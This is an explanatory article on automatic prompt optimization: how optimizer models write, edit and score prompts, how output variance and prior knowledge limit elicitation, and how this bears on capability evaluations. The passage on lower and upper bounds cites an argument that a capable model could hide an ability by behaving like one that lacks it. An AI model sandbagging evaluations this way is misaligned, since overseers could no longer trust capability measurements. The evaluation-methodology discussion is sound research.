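# Language models that write, edit and score prompts: how prior knowledge and output variability limit elicitation

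## What automatic prompt search is and what it elicits

Automatic prompt search, also called automatic prompt optimization, uses software to find wording that makes a language model do a task well. In its most common recent form, one model writes candidate instructions, another answers questions under them, and some procedure grades the answers. Engineers use it to get better results from a model without retraining it. It is also useful for testing models for dangerous abilities, because a model can fail a test under one wording and pass it under another.

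This happens even on simple tasks. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) told small open models to write a word without a given letter. When the instruction asked for a word that "omits" the letter, UltraLM-13B succeeded 62% of the time. When they changed "omits" to "lacks", it succeeded 19% of the time. The same change raised Flan-T5-XL's success rate from 54% to 81%. These are striking examples picked from a large collection, and for 11 of the 16 models tested, swapping those two words changed average accuracy by seven points or less. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted from the two instructions which would work better for each model.

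Wording matters less on other tasks. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) introduced APE, an early automatic prompt search system, in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. They had four models write instructions for giving the antonym of a word ("won", "lost"). The best instruction from each scored 82% or 83% when the same model followed it. Wording may barely affect how well strong models do. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models scored 97–99% on the US law school admission test whether they received no prompt, an expert persona or a constrained answer format.

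### The three roles and the objective

The *target model* is the model that receives the prompt and whose performance is measured. The *optimizer model* writes or revises prompts, following an instruction called the *meta-prompt*. One model can fill both roles. The *scorer* grades each candidate prompt. For antonyms, it can be a short program that compares the target model's answers with a list. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as a loop that starts with one or more candidates, measures them, uses the results to make new ones, and stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the scores level off.

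Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers*, write the goal as a maximization over prompts that the optimizer generates. With the target's randomness made explicit, it looks like this:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p\in P}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim M(\cdot\mid p,x)}\,[\,s(a,y)\,]$$

Here *x* is a question ("won"), *y* is the correct answer ("lost"), *a* is the answer that the target model *M* gives under prompt *p*, and *s* is the score, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The inner average is over the target's random answers to one question, and the outer average is over questions. If the target answers "lost" to "won" nine times in ten under some prompt, that question contributes 0.9 to the prompt's average score.

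The maximum covers only *P*, the prompts that the optimizer wrote, and the best of those may score much lower than the best possible prompt. A search can only estimate the two averages, using a limited number of questions and *runs*. A run is one answer to one question under one prompt.

### Random answers and unseen questions

The inner average is there because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a probability distribution over outputs. In *sampling*, the model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a number, software turns the numbers into probabilities and draws one token, and the process repeats. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its number and T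 is the *temperature*, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If the only candidates are "lost", with a 2, and "lose", with a 1, the model produces "lost" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2.

As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Even greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable, because of how parallel hardware rounds sums and how servers batch requests. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, ran identical questions repeatedly with greedy decoding and found that the correctness of the answers differed between runs in 0.2–4.9% of cases.

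Limited samples are also why researchers split their examples. The optimizer can use the *training* examples to write candidate prompts, and scores on the *validation* examples determine which candidate wins. The *held-out test* questions are used for neither, so only they give a fair estimate of the winner's performance. Some studies use the same examples for writing and choosing, which does little harm as long as the test questions stay separate.

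Without a separate test set, the winning prompt's score is too high, because the search selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose a search compares 50 prompts, the default number in Zhou and colleagues' work, and scores each on its own 100 questions. If every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone will spread the measured accuracies with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the top prompt will score near 80%. On new questions, it will average about 70%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers who want the single best instruction to check it on a new set of samples.

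### Elicitation and the lower bound

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show an ability or knowledge that its weights, the numbers fixed by training, already hold. For example, on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, a 2022 OpenAI model scored 17.7% when given only the question. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score to 78.7%, and a longer version that Zhou and colleagues found by automatic search raised it to 82.0%. Neither sentence contains any arithmetic, so the arithmetic must have come from the model. Accuracy also depended on the wording, ranging from 45.7% to 82.0% across ten phrases that all served to start the model reasoning.

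An evaluator who stopped at 17.7% would have badly underestimated that model, and the same mistake about a dangerous ability could have serious consequences. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says evaluators should aim to find the score a model could reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting and computing time as a motivated bad actor would use. If a developer puts in less effort, someone may find a new technique after release that shows the safeguards were too weak for the model. The paper also concedes that testing has no clear stopping point, because there is always another way to improve the score.

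So evaluators usually read a score under one prompt as a *lower bound* on what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more bluntly that a claim about a model's capabilities, made without describing how testers elicited them, is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which the elicitation method affected performance on certain tasks much more than the model version did. Developers have partly adjusted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model family, replaces single scores with curves that show performance at different levels of reasoning effort.

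An upper bound is much harder to get. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that behavioral tests can never provide one unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. To account for one kind of non-cooperation, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, counts refusals as successes, which gives what OpenAI calls a conservative upper bound. This corrects for refusals that OpenAI's detectors catch, but not for cases where the model tried and failed because the prompt was bad.

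The score is a valid lower bound only if it beats guessing and holds up on held-out questions, and if the answers did not come from the prompt.

### From search results to abilities

That last condition matters because people often conclude from a successful search that the model had the ability all along. If an optimizer writes a prompt containing fifty words and their opposites, and the target then does well on those fifty words, we learn only that it can look up answers in the prompt. *Provision* means putting knowledge into the prompt that the target lacks, and a higher score can reflect provision, elicitation or both. A gain from "Let's think step by step" is easy to classify as elicitation because the phrase contains no knowledge about the task. A gain from a long prompt full of rules and domain facts is harder to classify, and the same doubt applies to gradient-based searches for prompts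 that draw facts out of a model. Provision can also be accidental. When Zhou and colleagues had a model called OPT-175B write the antonym instruction, its best attempt included a worked example ("unwrapped", "wrapped").

It is less safe to conclude that a model lacks an ability because no prompt in the search brought it out. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, the target model had to identify which of two sentences stated the cause and which the effect. With GLM-130B as the optimizer, the best instruction was "read each sentence aloud", and the target scored 48%, about chance. With InstructGPT as the optimizer, the same target scored 84%. Someone who had used only GLM-130B might have concluded that the target could not tell causes from effects.

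Changing the optimizer or the form of the prompt can widen a search. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares what happens inside a model when it gets the same task as an instruction and as worked examples. For each form, the paper identifies the 20 attention heads (small components that move information between words) that contributed most. In the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, the two sets shared only four heads. A search confined to instructions therefore does not try a partly separate way of eliciting the same ability. Faghih and colleagues label a question "absent" for a model when the model fails every wording they tested, and they say that other wordings might succeed.

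### Whose knowledge, and which kind of variation

The cause-and-effect result depended on the *prior knowledge* of both the optimizer and the target, meaning what each learned in training before it saw the prompt or the examples. The optimizer's prior knowledge determines which prompts it writes. Given "won" and "lost", it has to recognize that they are opposites, and it needs some sense of which instructions work. An optimizer can also do poorly for reasons other than missing knowledge. Zhou and colleagues attribute GLM-130B's poor results to its training to fill gaps with very short text. The target's prior knowledge limits what any instruction can elicit. If the target never learned an opposite for "scarce", a clearer instruction to give opposites will not help.

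The target's training also affects which wordings suit it. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) tested four questions that all prompted a model to classify news articles. "What is this piece of news regarding?" scored 40.9% and "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" scored 71.2%. They suspected that models do better with familiar wordings, and measured familiarity by perplexity, which is high when a text is unexpected to the model. On most tasks, lower perplexity went with better performance. In the largest OPT model, the correlation between perplexity and performance was −0.41 for antonyms but +0.35 for film reviews. Familiarity thus affects performance, but not consistently across tasks. The same wording can also be more familiar to one model than to another, which may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues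 saw a large drop in performance when they gave GPT-3 instructions written and selected with InstructGPT, or the reverse.

*Output variability* comes in two kinds as well. A target's answers differ between repeated runs of one prompt, and they differ between prompts that mean the same thing. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark for sensitivity to wording, separates the two with the law of total variance. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question, P the wording and R the run, then

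$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid D])+\mathbb{E}_D[\mathrm{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid D,P])]+\mathbb{E}_{D,P}[\mathrm{Var}_R(Y\mid D,P)]$$

The terms measure, in order, how much questions differ in difficulty, how much wording matters, and how much answers vary from run to run. If a model always gets a question right under half of the wordings and always gets it wrong under the rest, all the variance for that question comes from the wording, and a search can raise accuracy from 50% to 100%. If the model instead gets the question right on half of its runs under every wording, average accuracy is again 50%, but choosing among those wordings doesn't raise it.

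Averaging over extra runs removes only the last term, so differences between prompts remain. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports such differences in a test where models ranked genes from the same experimental data. Two similar prompts could produce very different lists from a model even when each prompt gave nearly the same list every time. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so wording alone may not explain the whole difference. Faghih and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with paraphrases that independent judges had accepted as equivalent. They tested the small model Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods. One answer was right and the other wrong in 6.6% of comparisons between two runs of the same wording, and in 17.2% of comparisons between two different wordings. Changing the wording produced more disagreement than repeating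 it in 11 of their 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right.

Wording is not always the largest source of variation, though. Haase and colleagues gave 12 models ten prompts for inventing uses for a plastic bottle, with 100 runs of each. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and differences between runs accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and differences between runs for 34%. Comparing the number of ideas from a single run of each of two prompts would therefore mostly measure random variation between runs.

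## Generators: writing instructions from examples or past scores

A search can only choose among the prompts that its optimizer writes. A *generator* is an optimizer model that writes new instructions, either from examples of the task or from earlier prompts and their scores. Each instruction is a guess based on the model's prior knowledge of tasks and of how people word instructions.

### What a few examples leave open

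Suppose the task is to list the words in a sentence that start with a given letter, one of the 24 tasks on which Zhou and colleagues tested APE. A generator gets three input-output pairs:

1. "The cat sat by the door. [c]" gives "cat".
2. "We sold maps in June. [m]" gives "maps".
3. "Birds sing at dawn. [s]" gives "sing".

Here are four instructions it might write, with the answers each would produce if the target followed it exactly.

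| Candidate instruction | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Write every word that starts with the letter in brackets. | cat | maps | sing | 3 of 3 |
| B. Write the first word that starts with the letter in brackets. | cat | maps | sing | 3 of 3 |
| C. Write the noun that starts with the letter in brackets. | cat | maps | (none) | 2 of 3 |
| D. Write the second word of the sentence. | cat | sold | sing | 2 of 3 |

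The pairs rule out C and D, but they can't separate A from B because no sentence has two words that start with the right letter. More sentences like these wouldn't help. "My mother made soup. [m]" would separate them, since A gives three words and B gives one.

Until such a pair turns up, the generator's prior knowledge decides which of the two it is more likely to write. An ideal guesser would follow Bayes' rule:

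$$P(\rho\mid D)\propto P(D\mid\rho)\,P(\rho)$$

Here *ρ* is an instruction and *D* is the set of pairs. A and B predict the pairs equally well, so seeing the pairs doesn't change the guesser's odds between them. A real generator only approximates this, but it will still tend to write B if "the first word" is the more common request in its training data.

B is a mistake that has occurred in practice. The best instruction that Zhou and colleagues report for this task was "to find the first word that starts with the letter given in brackets", and it scored 68%. If the target followed it exactly, about 32% of the test questions had more than one matching word. Three randomly chosen pairs would then all be uninformative 31% of the time (0.68³), and five pairs 15% of the time. Testing candidates on more questions helps only if the generator wrote A as well as B. We can't tell from the result whether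 the generator never wrote A or the target did worse with it.

Prompt searches also need more examples when the candidates differ only slightly. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) describes a small experiment in which GPT-2 and Gemma-3 received short prompts for positive or negative reviews. A 50% chance of finding the best prompt required 1,000 to 2,000 examples, while prompt searches typically use about 200.

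### APE: guess, test, filter

APE starts by having a model guess the instruction behind some input-output pairs. In *forward* generation, the meta-prompt describes someone giving a friend an instruction and five inputs, and the friend writing an output for each. It then lists the pairs and ends with "The instruction was", which the model completes. This works with any model that writes from left to right, but the instruction has to come last, whereas people usually put instructions before examples. *Reverse* generation puts a blank near the start ("I instructed my friend to ...") and the pairs after it, so it requires a model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text.

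APE generates many candidate instructions this way, 50 by default. The target model then answers a random subset of the training questions using each candidate, and APE keeps the highest-scoring fraction. It tests the remaining candidates on more questions, so most of the computation goes to promising ones. The score can be the share of correct answers or the probability the target model assigns to the correct answers. Finally, APE returns the candidate with the highest score on the full training set.

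APE can also *resample* between rounds by giving the model one good instruction and asking for a variation "while keeping the semantic meaning". Zhou and colleagues found that this improved the average candidate, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and the top instruction tended to stay the same. On six tasks, resampling helped slightly where the one-round version fell short of human prompts and made little difference elsewhere, so they left it off by default. The meta-prompt probably explains part of this, since it asks for a better wording of an existing idea and isn't designed to produce a different one.

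For their main results, Zhou and colleagues used five pairs per task, with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, as the target. Across the 24 tasks, APE's interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, was 0.810, compared with 0.749 for instructions written by people. APE matched or beat the human instruction on all 24 tasks, and on 17 of 21 harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection. It also beat an earlier method on all 24 of the original tasks. That method generated instructions the same way but used the model's first guess without testing alternatives, so much of APE's advantage came from writing many guesses and filtering them.

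These results are dated, since developers replaced InstructGPT long ago. "Human level" was also a weaker result than it sounds, because human-written and generated instructions both sometimes did badly. APE's best instruction for synonyms scored 22%. For rhymes, its best mark was 100%, from an unrelated instruction to write a function that capitalizes the first letter of a string. The target model repeated the input word, and the grading program accepted the answer because every word rhymes with itself. An instruction to write a rhyming word scored 55%.

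### OPRO: guess again, with the scores in view

APE never gives its generator the scores of its earlier instructions. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, a method that does. Its meta-prompt lists the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, from worst to best. It also contains three example questions with their answers, and a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. The generator writes eight instructions per step. OPRO tests each one on the target model and adds the best to the list for the next step.

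The best-known result comes from GSM8K, a set of grade school math word problems. The target was Google's PaLM 2-L, and the generator was a version of it trained to follow instructions. The search started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored about 60% on the training questions. "Let's break it down!" reached 71.3% at the fourth step, and "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% at the sixth. Step 107 produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." That instruction scored 80.2% on the test questions, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% for no instruction.

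Yang and colleagues list the instruction with the highest *test* score for each pair of models, so luck probably raised the 80.2% a little. With 1,319 test questions, the standard error of one such score is about 1.1 points, so luck can't explain the whole 8.4-point gap. A more serious reservation is the amount of computation. They tested each candidate on about 260 questions, and a full search of 200 steps can produce 1,600 candidates, which would require roughly 400,000 answers. However, most of the improvement came by step six.

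Yang and colleagues found that OPRO's search got worse when they left either the past scores or the example questions out of the meta-prompt. They also compared OPRO with a version that wrote 50 instructions in a single step, after seeing only the starting instruction, its score and the examples. None of the 50 beat "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8% on the test. OPRO's best instruction after five steps, or about 40 candidates, scored 76.3%. The gap was smaller on a second task, about sports, where OPRO scored 84.5% and the single-step version scored 80.0%.

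The apparent contradiction with APE's finding that further rounds add little may arise because APE's generator is asked only to paraphrase one good instruction. OPRO's generator sees many instructions and is asked for a different, better one, so it can drop an idea that isn't working. However, the comparison with 50-guess searches covers only two tasks, and one of those searches may have used a generator that was unusually poor for its meta-prompt, since APE did well on its own tasks with 50 guesses.

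Past scores are also a rough guide, because similar sentences can have very different scores. With PaLM 2-L, "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, and "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored 49.4%. The second sentence roughly combines the first with "Let's think step by step", yet it did worse than either. APE's longer version of "Let's think step by step" scored higher than the original on GSM8K with InstructGPT (43.0% to 40.7%), but lower with PaLM 2-L (58.8% to 71.8%). A generator that infers from the list of past scores that "step by step" is good, or that longer instructions are better, will often be wrong.

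When Yang and colleagues set the temperature of OPRO's generator to 0.5 or lower, it often repeated the same instruction for tens of steps. At 1.5 and above, it more often ignored the list of earlier instructions. *CAPO* (2025), which compares prompt optimizers, also notes that OPRO can produce the same prompts at every step. A poor starting point can slow the search too, because bad instructions stay on the list until better ones replace them. Instructions often scored 5–20% higher on the training questions than on the test questions.

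Yang and colleagues saw more failures when they used the same method to minimize mathematical functions. The models stated wrong function values, described their next point as new but repeated one already on the list, and stopped improving even though better points were nearby. Those failures come from numerical problems, so they only suggest what might go wrong with prompts. But they make it doubtful that a model given a list of scores works out a direction of improvement the way a numerical optimizer does.

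### Why small models gained little from OPRO

*Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) repeated the GSM8K search with smaller open models and Google's larger Gemini-Pro. Each model wrote prompts for itself.

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | OPRO's best | Instruction that OPRO found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2-7b | 24.3% | 29.8% | "The correlation is present" |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 32.1% | "Using the provided information, we can find the solution" |
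| LLaMa-2-13b | 32.8% | 31.2% | "Let's think about" |
| LLaMa-2-70b | 39.4% | 28.0% | "The correlation is present" |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3% | 76.9% | A long sentence on precision in grade school mathematics |

Three of the four smaller models found instructions that scored lower than a simple handwritten one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models reason too poorly to optimize their own prompts. In their supporting example, LLaMa-2-13b received a list of points and function values and had to propose a better point. It replied that it had tried gradient descent without success, and asked for help. The same model was also very sensitive to the meta-prompt. When the search was run with four versions of it, the best instruction from each search scored between 10.4% and 31.2%.

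The search with LLaMa-2-70b probably fell short because the model never wrote a good enough candidate. The search tested each candidate on about 260 questions, which is usually enough to detect an 11-point gap, so it would probably have kept "Let's think step by step" if the model had written it. For LLaMa-2-13b the gap was only 1.5 points, which chance could easily hide.

Model size is a less convincing explanation than it first appears. With the same sentence, "The correlation is present", the smallest model, LLaMa-2-7b, gained 5.5 points and the 70-billion-parameter model lost 11.4. The sentence has nothing to do with arithmetic, so LLaMa-2-7b's gain looks more like luck than insight into the task. Each model also wrote prompts for itself, so a weak generator was always paired with a weak target. In one additional run, LLaMa-2-13b wrote the prompts and Gemini-Pro did the scoring. The paper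 reports a 5% gain from this change but calls the effect minimal, so the run does little to separate the two roles.

Later evidence fits the general pattern. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) found that OPRO with a larger model greatly improved performance on two tasks that require reasoning over financial documents and slightly improved it on a third. On a fourth task, with medical questions, OPRO still reduced performance, but by less than with smaller models. The paper recommends testing whether OPRO works with a chosen model before relying on it.

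### Mutating existing prompts

Evolutionary methods maintain a population of prompts, change some of them and keep the best. In older evolutionary algorithms, the changes, called mutations, were random. Here a language model makes them, so a mutation is usually a readable instruction, and the model's prior knowledge shapes it.

EvoPrompt (2023) has two versions. The genetic version has the model combine two existing prompts and then alter the result. The other version, based on an algorithm called differential evolution, first has the model identify where two prompts differ. Promptbreeder, from the same year, also has a model mutate existing prompts.

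EvoPrompt's generator sees no examples of the task, so its only information about the task comes from the starting prompts. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, EvoPrompt started from "Let's solve the problem." and "Here is the answer.", and both versions made performance on GSM8K worse. When the starting prompts named the task, in this case one about sports, the differential version improved on them. Yang and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, but their explanation is plausible: recombining two generic sentences gives a model few clues that the questions are about arithmetic.

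### Does a stronger generator find better prompts?

A simple calculation shows why generator strength could matter. If each guess has an independent chance *q* of being good enough, then the chance that *N* guesses include at least one good one is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

If *q* is 2%, the chance that at least one guess succeeds is 8% with four guesses, 64% with 50 and 92% with 128. A weaker generator can therefore make up for a low *q* by guessing more. If *q* is zero because the generator lacks the idea, more guesses don't help.

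Zhou and colleagues saw the first of these cases. They had eight OpenAI models write 250 instructions each. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions wrote better ones on average, but even small models wrote some good ones, and filtering picked them out. The larger models were also cheaper overall because they wrote shorter instructions, which cost less to test. As the number of guesses rose from 4 to 128, accuracy rose by smaller and smaller amounts, reaching the human level at 64.

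OPRO's results showed that the strongest model isn't always the best generator. GPT-4 was the weakest of four generators for both target models. With PaLM 2-L as the target, GPT-4's best instruction scored 74.5%, compared with 78.5% for the older GPT-3.5's. With text-bison as the target, GPT-4's best instruction scored 62.7%, slightly worse than "Let's think step by step" at 64.4%. These were single comparisons on one benchmark.

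In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, giving 15 models the same evolutionary search. Each model saw a few of the best solutions with their scores and had to write better ones. The models searched for prompts that GPT-4o mini would use to summarize dialogues and simplify text, and for short routes through a set of cities. The table gives final scores for five of the models, normalized to a scale of 0 to 100.

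| Model that wrote the candidates | Prompts | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 95.9 | 57.1 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 80.4 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.4 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o | 70.9 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 68.5 | 54.1 |

The larger models were clearly better at finding routes, but not at writing prompts. Gemma, with 4 billion parameters, wrote better prompts than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had the highest average score of all 15 models when they attempted the problems without a search. Across all the tasks, this initial ability partly predicted the final result, but how often a model improved on the best solution so far explained about twice as much of the variation. Good optimizers tended to make small changes to solutions that already worked, and the average novelty of a model's proposals did not predict its success.

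The prompt scores need some caution because they average only two runs per task, normalizing can make small differences look large, and the final scores come from the same questions that guided the search. The searches also began with ten existing prompts for each task, so they test how well a model improves a reasonable prompt more than whether it could have guessed the task from a handful of pairs.

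The amount of data can also change which generator looks best. *Revisiting Prompt Optimization with Large Reasoning Models* (Srivastava and Yao, 2025) tested four models as both prompt writers and targets on event extraction, the task of finding the events in a text and who took part in them. The prompt writers also read the target's errors, so this is only indirect evidence about generators. With 15 training examples, GPT-4o wrote better prompts than the stronger GPT-4.5 for all four targets, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best. With 120 examples and an equally short search, GPT-4.5 overtook GPT-4o for every target. With GPT-4o as the target, GPT-4.5's prompt scored 27.5 on a 100-point accuracy measure and GPT-4o's own scored 22.3.

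An evaluator can't assume that a generator will help just because it is far better at the task than its target. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to write prompts for eight weaker models. Gemini solved about 55% of their chess puzzles, while the targets solved between 6% and 32% before optimization. They tried six methods, including one that works from scores alone and two that only select worked examples and need no generator. Depending on the method and the target, performance rose, stayed the same or fell.

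## Editors: revising instructions from recorded errors

A score shows that a prompt failed but not how. The 68% score of the "first word" instruction, for example, did not show that some sentences contain several matching words. An *editor* is an optimizer model that revises an existing prompt after reading the target's errors. Suppose the target answered "my" to "My mother made soup. [m]", when the correct answer was "my, mother, made". An editor that reads this error can infer that the instruction produces too few words, and change "the first word" to "every word".

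Most editors follow the same cycle. The target answers some questions under the current prompt. The editor explains why the wrong answers were wrong and rewrites the prompt to remove the cause of the errors. A scorer then tests the rewrite. Researchers call the editor's explanation *reflection*. Cui and colleagues distinguish methods that infer an instruction from examples, which need no earlier prompt, from feedback methods, which revise an existing one. An editor therefore needs a *seed prompt*, though a rough draft is usually enough.

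The cause an editor gives for an error is a guess, because the editor reads the questions and answers, and sometimes the target's written reasoning, but can't observe what made the target answer as it did. A rewrite can also raise the score for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

### ProTeGi: criticism as a "gradient"

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of treating written criticism as a gradient. Its method, ProTeGi, starts from a prompt that an engineer wrote in one quick pass, such as "Is the following text hate speech?" The target labels a batch of 64 examples, and ProTeGi collects the errors in groups of four. For each group, the editor reads the current prompt and the errors, then writes four reasons why the prompt could have led to them. These reasons are the "gradients". The editor then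 writes a new prompt that addresses one of the reasons, and two paraphrases of each new prompt. Each of the editor's three tasks has its own meta-prompt.

From 16 errors, the editor writes 16 criticisms, 16 new prompts and 32 paraphrases. ProTeGi picks eight of the 48 resulting prompts at random and tests only them, giving more test questions to those that do well. The best four prompts go on to the next round, in a procedure called beam search.

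Using GPT-3.5 as the target model, Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi on four yes-or-no tasks: detecting jailbreak attempts (messages meant to make a model break its rules), hate speech, false political statements and Arabic sarcasm. On average, it improved on the engineers' prompts by 15.3% and beat an APE-style search with the same number of candidates by 3.9%, so paraphrasing and selection alone would have produced roughly three quarters of the gain. In a larger repetition with 12 trials per method, accuracy on jailbreaks was 81% with ProTeGi and 76% with the APE-style search, but the gap was only one or two points on the other three tasks. The main results also use the best *test* score among the final four prompts, which slightly inflates the improvement over the starting prompt.

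Some of the edits were bad. In one case, the target failed to flag a message that asked for common child grooming techniques "for my school project". The editor's criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreak attacks, and it rewrote the prompt to detect messages related to child grooming, which is a different task. In another, the editor attributed an error about hate speech to sarcasm, but its new prompt gave a general definition of hate speech and didn't mention sarcasm. Pryzant and colleagues concluded that the editor had used its own knowledge instead of the criticism.

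### Where the gradient analogy breaks down

In the training of a neural network, the gradient is a list of slopes. Each slope measures how fast the loss *L*, a number for how badly the network is doing, changes with one parameter. Training moves the parameters *θ* a small distance downhill:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

If *L* is *θ*² and *θ* is 3, the slope is 6. With a step size *α* of 0.1, the update lowers *θ* from 3 to 2.4 and the loss from 9 to 5.76. A small enough step lowers the loss unless the slope is zero.

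A criticism such as "the prompt asks for too few words" comes with no such guarantee, because it is an opinion about the cause of the errors and may be wrong. It also has no step size, so Pryzant and colleagues let the editor decide how much of the prompt to change.

Written criticisms can't be averaged like numerical gradients, which become less noisy with larger batches because random errors in the slopes partly cancel. Software can only join the criticisms together or ask a model to summarize them. *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (2025) gives examples from a search with batches of 100, in which later criticisms repeated or contradicted earlier ones. The editor's criticisms first favored detailed reasoning and then described the prompt as encouraging verbosity.

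*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the gradient metaphor to systems that chain several model calls, passing criticism backward from the final answer to each earlier step. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.9% to 81.1% when GPT-4o edited its prompts. In long chains, however, the criticism can grow until it no longer fits in a model's input, and summarizing it can leave the early steps with advice too generic to use. *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls these problems exploding and vanishing textual gradients, after the problems in neural network training where numerical gradients become too large or too small.

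Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the analogy most directly in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both target and editor on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. If criticism worked like a gradient, showing the editor wrong answer keys should have ruined the prompts, but scores did not drop significantly on any of the three tasks. Long training on 30 questions should have made the prompts fit those questions better and better, but scores after ten passes were about the same as after one. They also compared the chain of criticisms with a single request to rewrite the prompt. The only significant difference was that the chain did better on the logic puzzles when every rewrite was accepted untested. With 30 trials per condition, the experiment would usually have detected a large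 effect but could have missed a moderate one.

Other experiments did find something like overfitting. In Pryzant and colleagues' experiments, test scores peaked after about three rounds. In *STEVE* (2026), performance eventually fell when an editor worked repeatedly on only hard examples. Melcer and colleagues suggest that recent models write a fairly complete prompt on the first attempt, which would leave little for later rounds to add.

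### GEPA: traces, feedback and an acceptance test

GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, drops the gradient metaphor and combines reflection with an evolutionary search. It can edit one prompt or a system with several, such as a question-answering system in which one prompt writes search queries and another summarizes what the search finds. It starts with a pool that contains only the seed, and then repeats these steps:

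1. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool and runs the system on three training questions. If the system has several prompts, it edits them in rotation.
2. It saves the *trace* of each run, meaning the inputs, the written reasoning, any tool calls and the outputs. A feedback function adds a score and a written comment. For a question that requires several documents, the comment lists the ones that the system has not yet found. For code, it can contain the compiler's error messages.
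3. The editor reads the current prompt, the traces, the scores and the comments, and writes a new prompt.
4. The system answers the same three questions under the new prompt. If the average score does not rise, GEPA discards the prompt.
5. If the score rises, GEPA adds the prompt to the pool and tests it on every validation question.

After using its allotted runs, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. Every prompt in the pool descends from the seed prompt, and GEPA has failed when the seed was defective.

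One evolved prompt shows what an editor can learn from traces. The seed prompt only told the model to write a second search query from a question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 mini adds that the first search has usually covered only one of the things the question asks about, and that the second should look for what is missing. In the prompt's example, the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, so the model should search for the region with a query such as "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

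That advice is mostly strategy, which a capable model could have worked out for itself. But GEPA's meta-prompt also includes an instruction for the editor to collect "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the prompt, because the target may not have it later. GEPA is therefore meant to supply knowledge as well as elicit it.

The acceptance test on three questions takes few runs but is very noisy. Suppose the target has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and the new prompt changes nothing. The new prompt will still score higher on the three questions 34% of the time. If the new prompt raises the chance to 70%, it will score higher only 54% of the time, so GEPA will discard nearly half of such edits. GEPA filters out many of the useless edits that pass by testing them on the validation questions, which is one reason it spends most of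 its runs on validation, but it cannot recover the good edits it discarded.

### Why a prompt with a lower average can survive

ProTeGi keeps the prompts with the best overall scores. GEPA identifies which prompt does best on each validation question. Suppose the pool contains three prompts and there are four validation questions, each scored 1 or 0.

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
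|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
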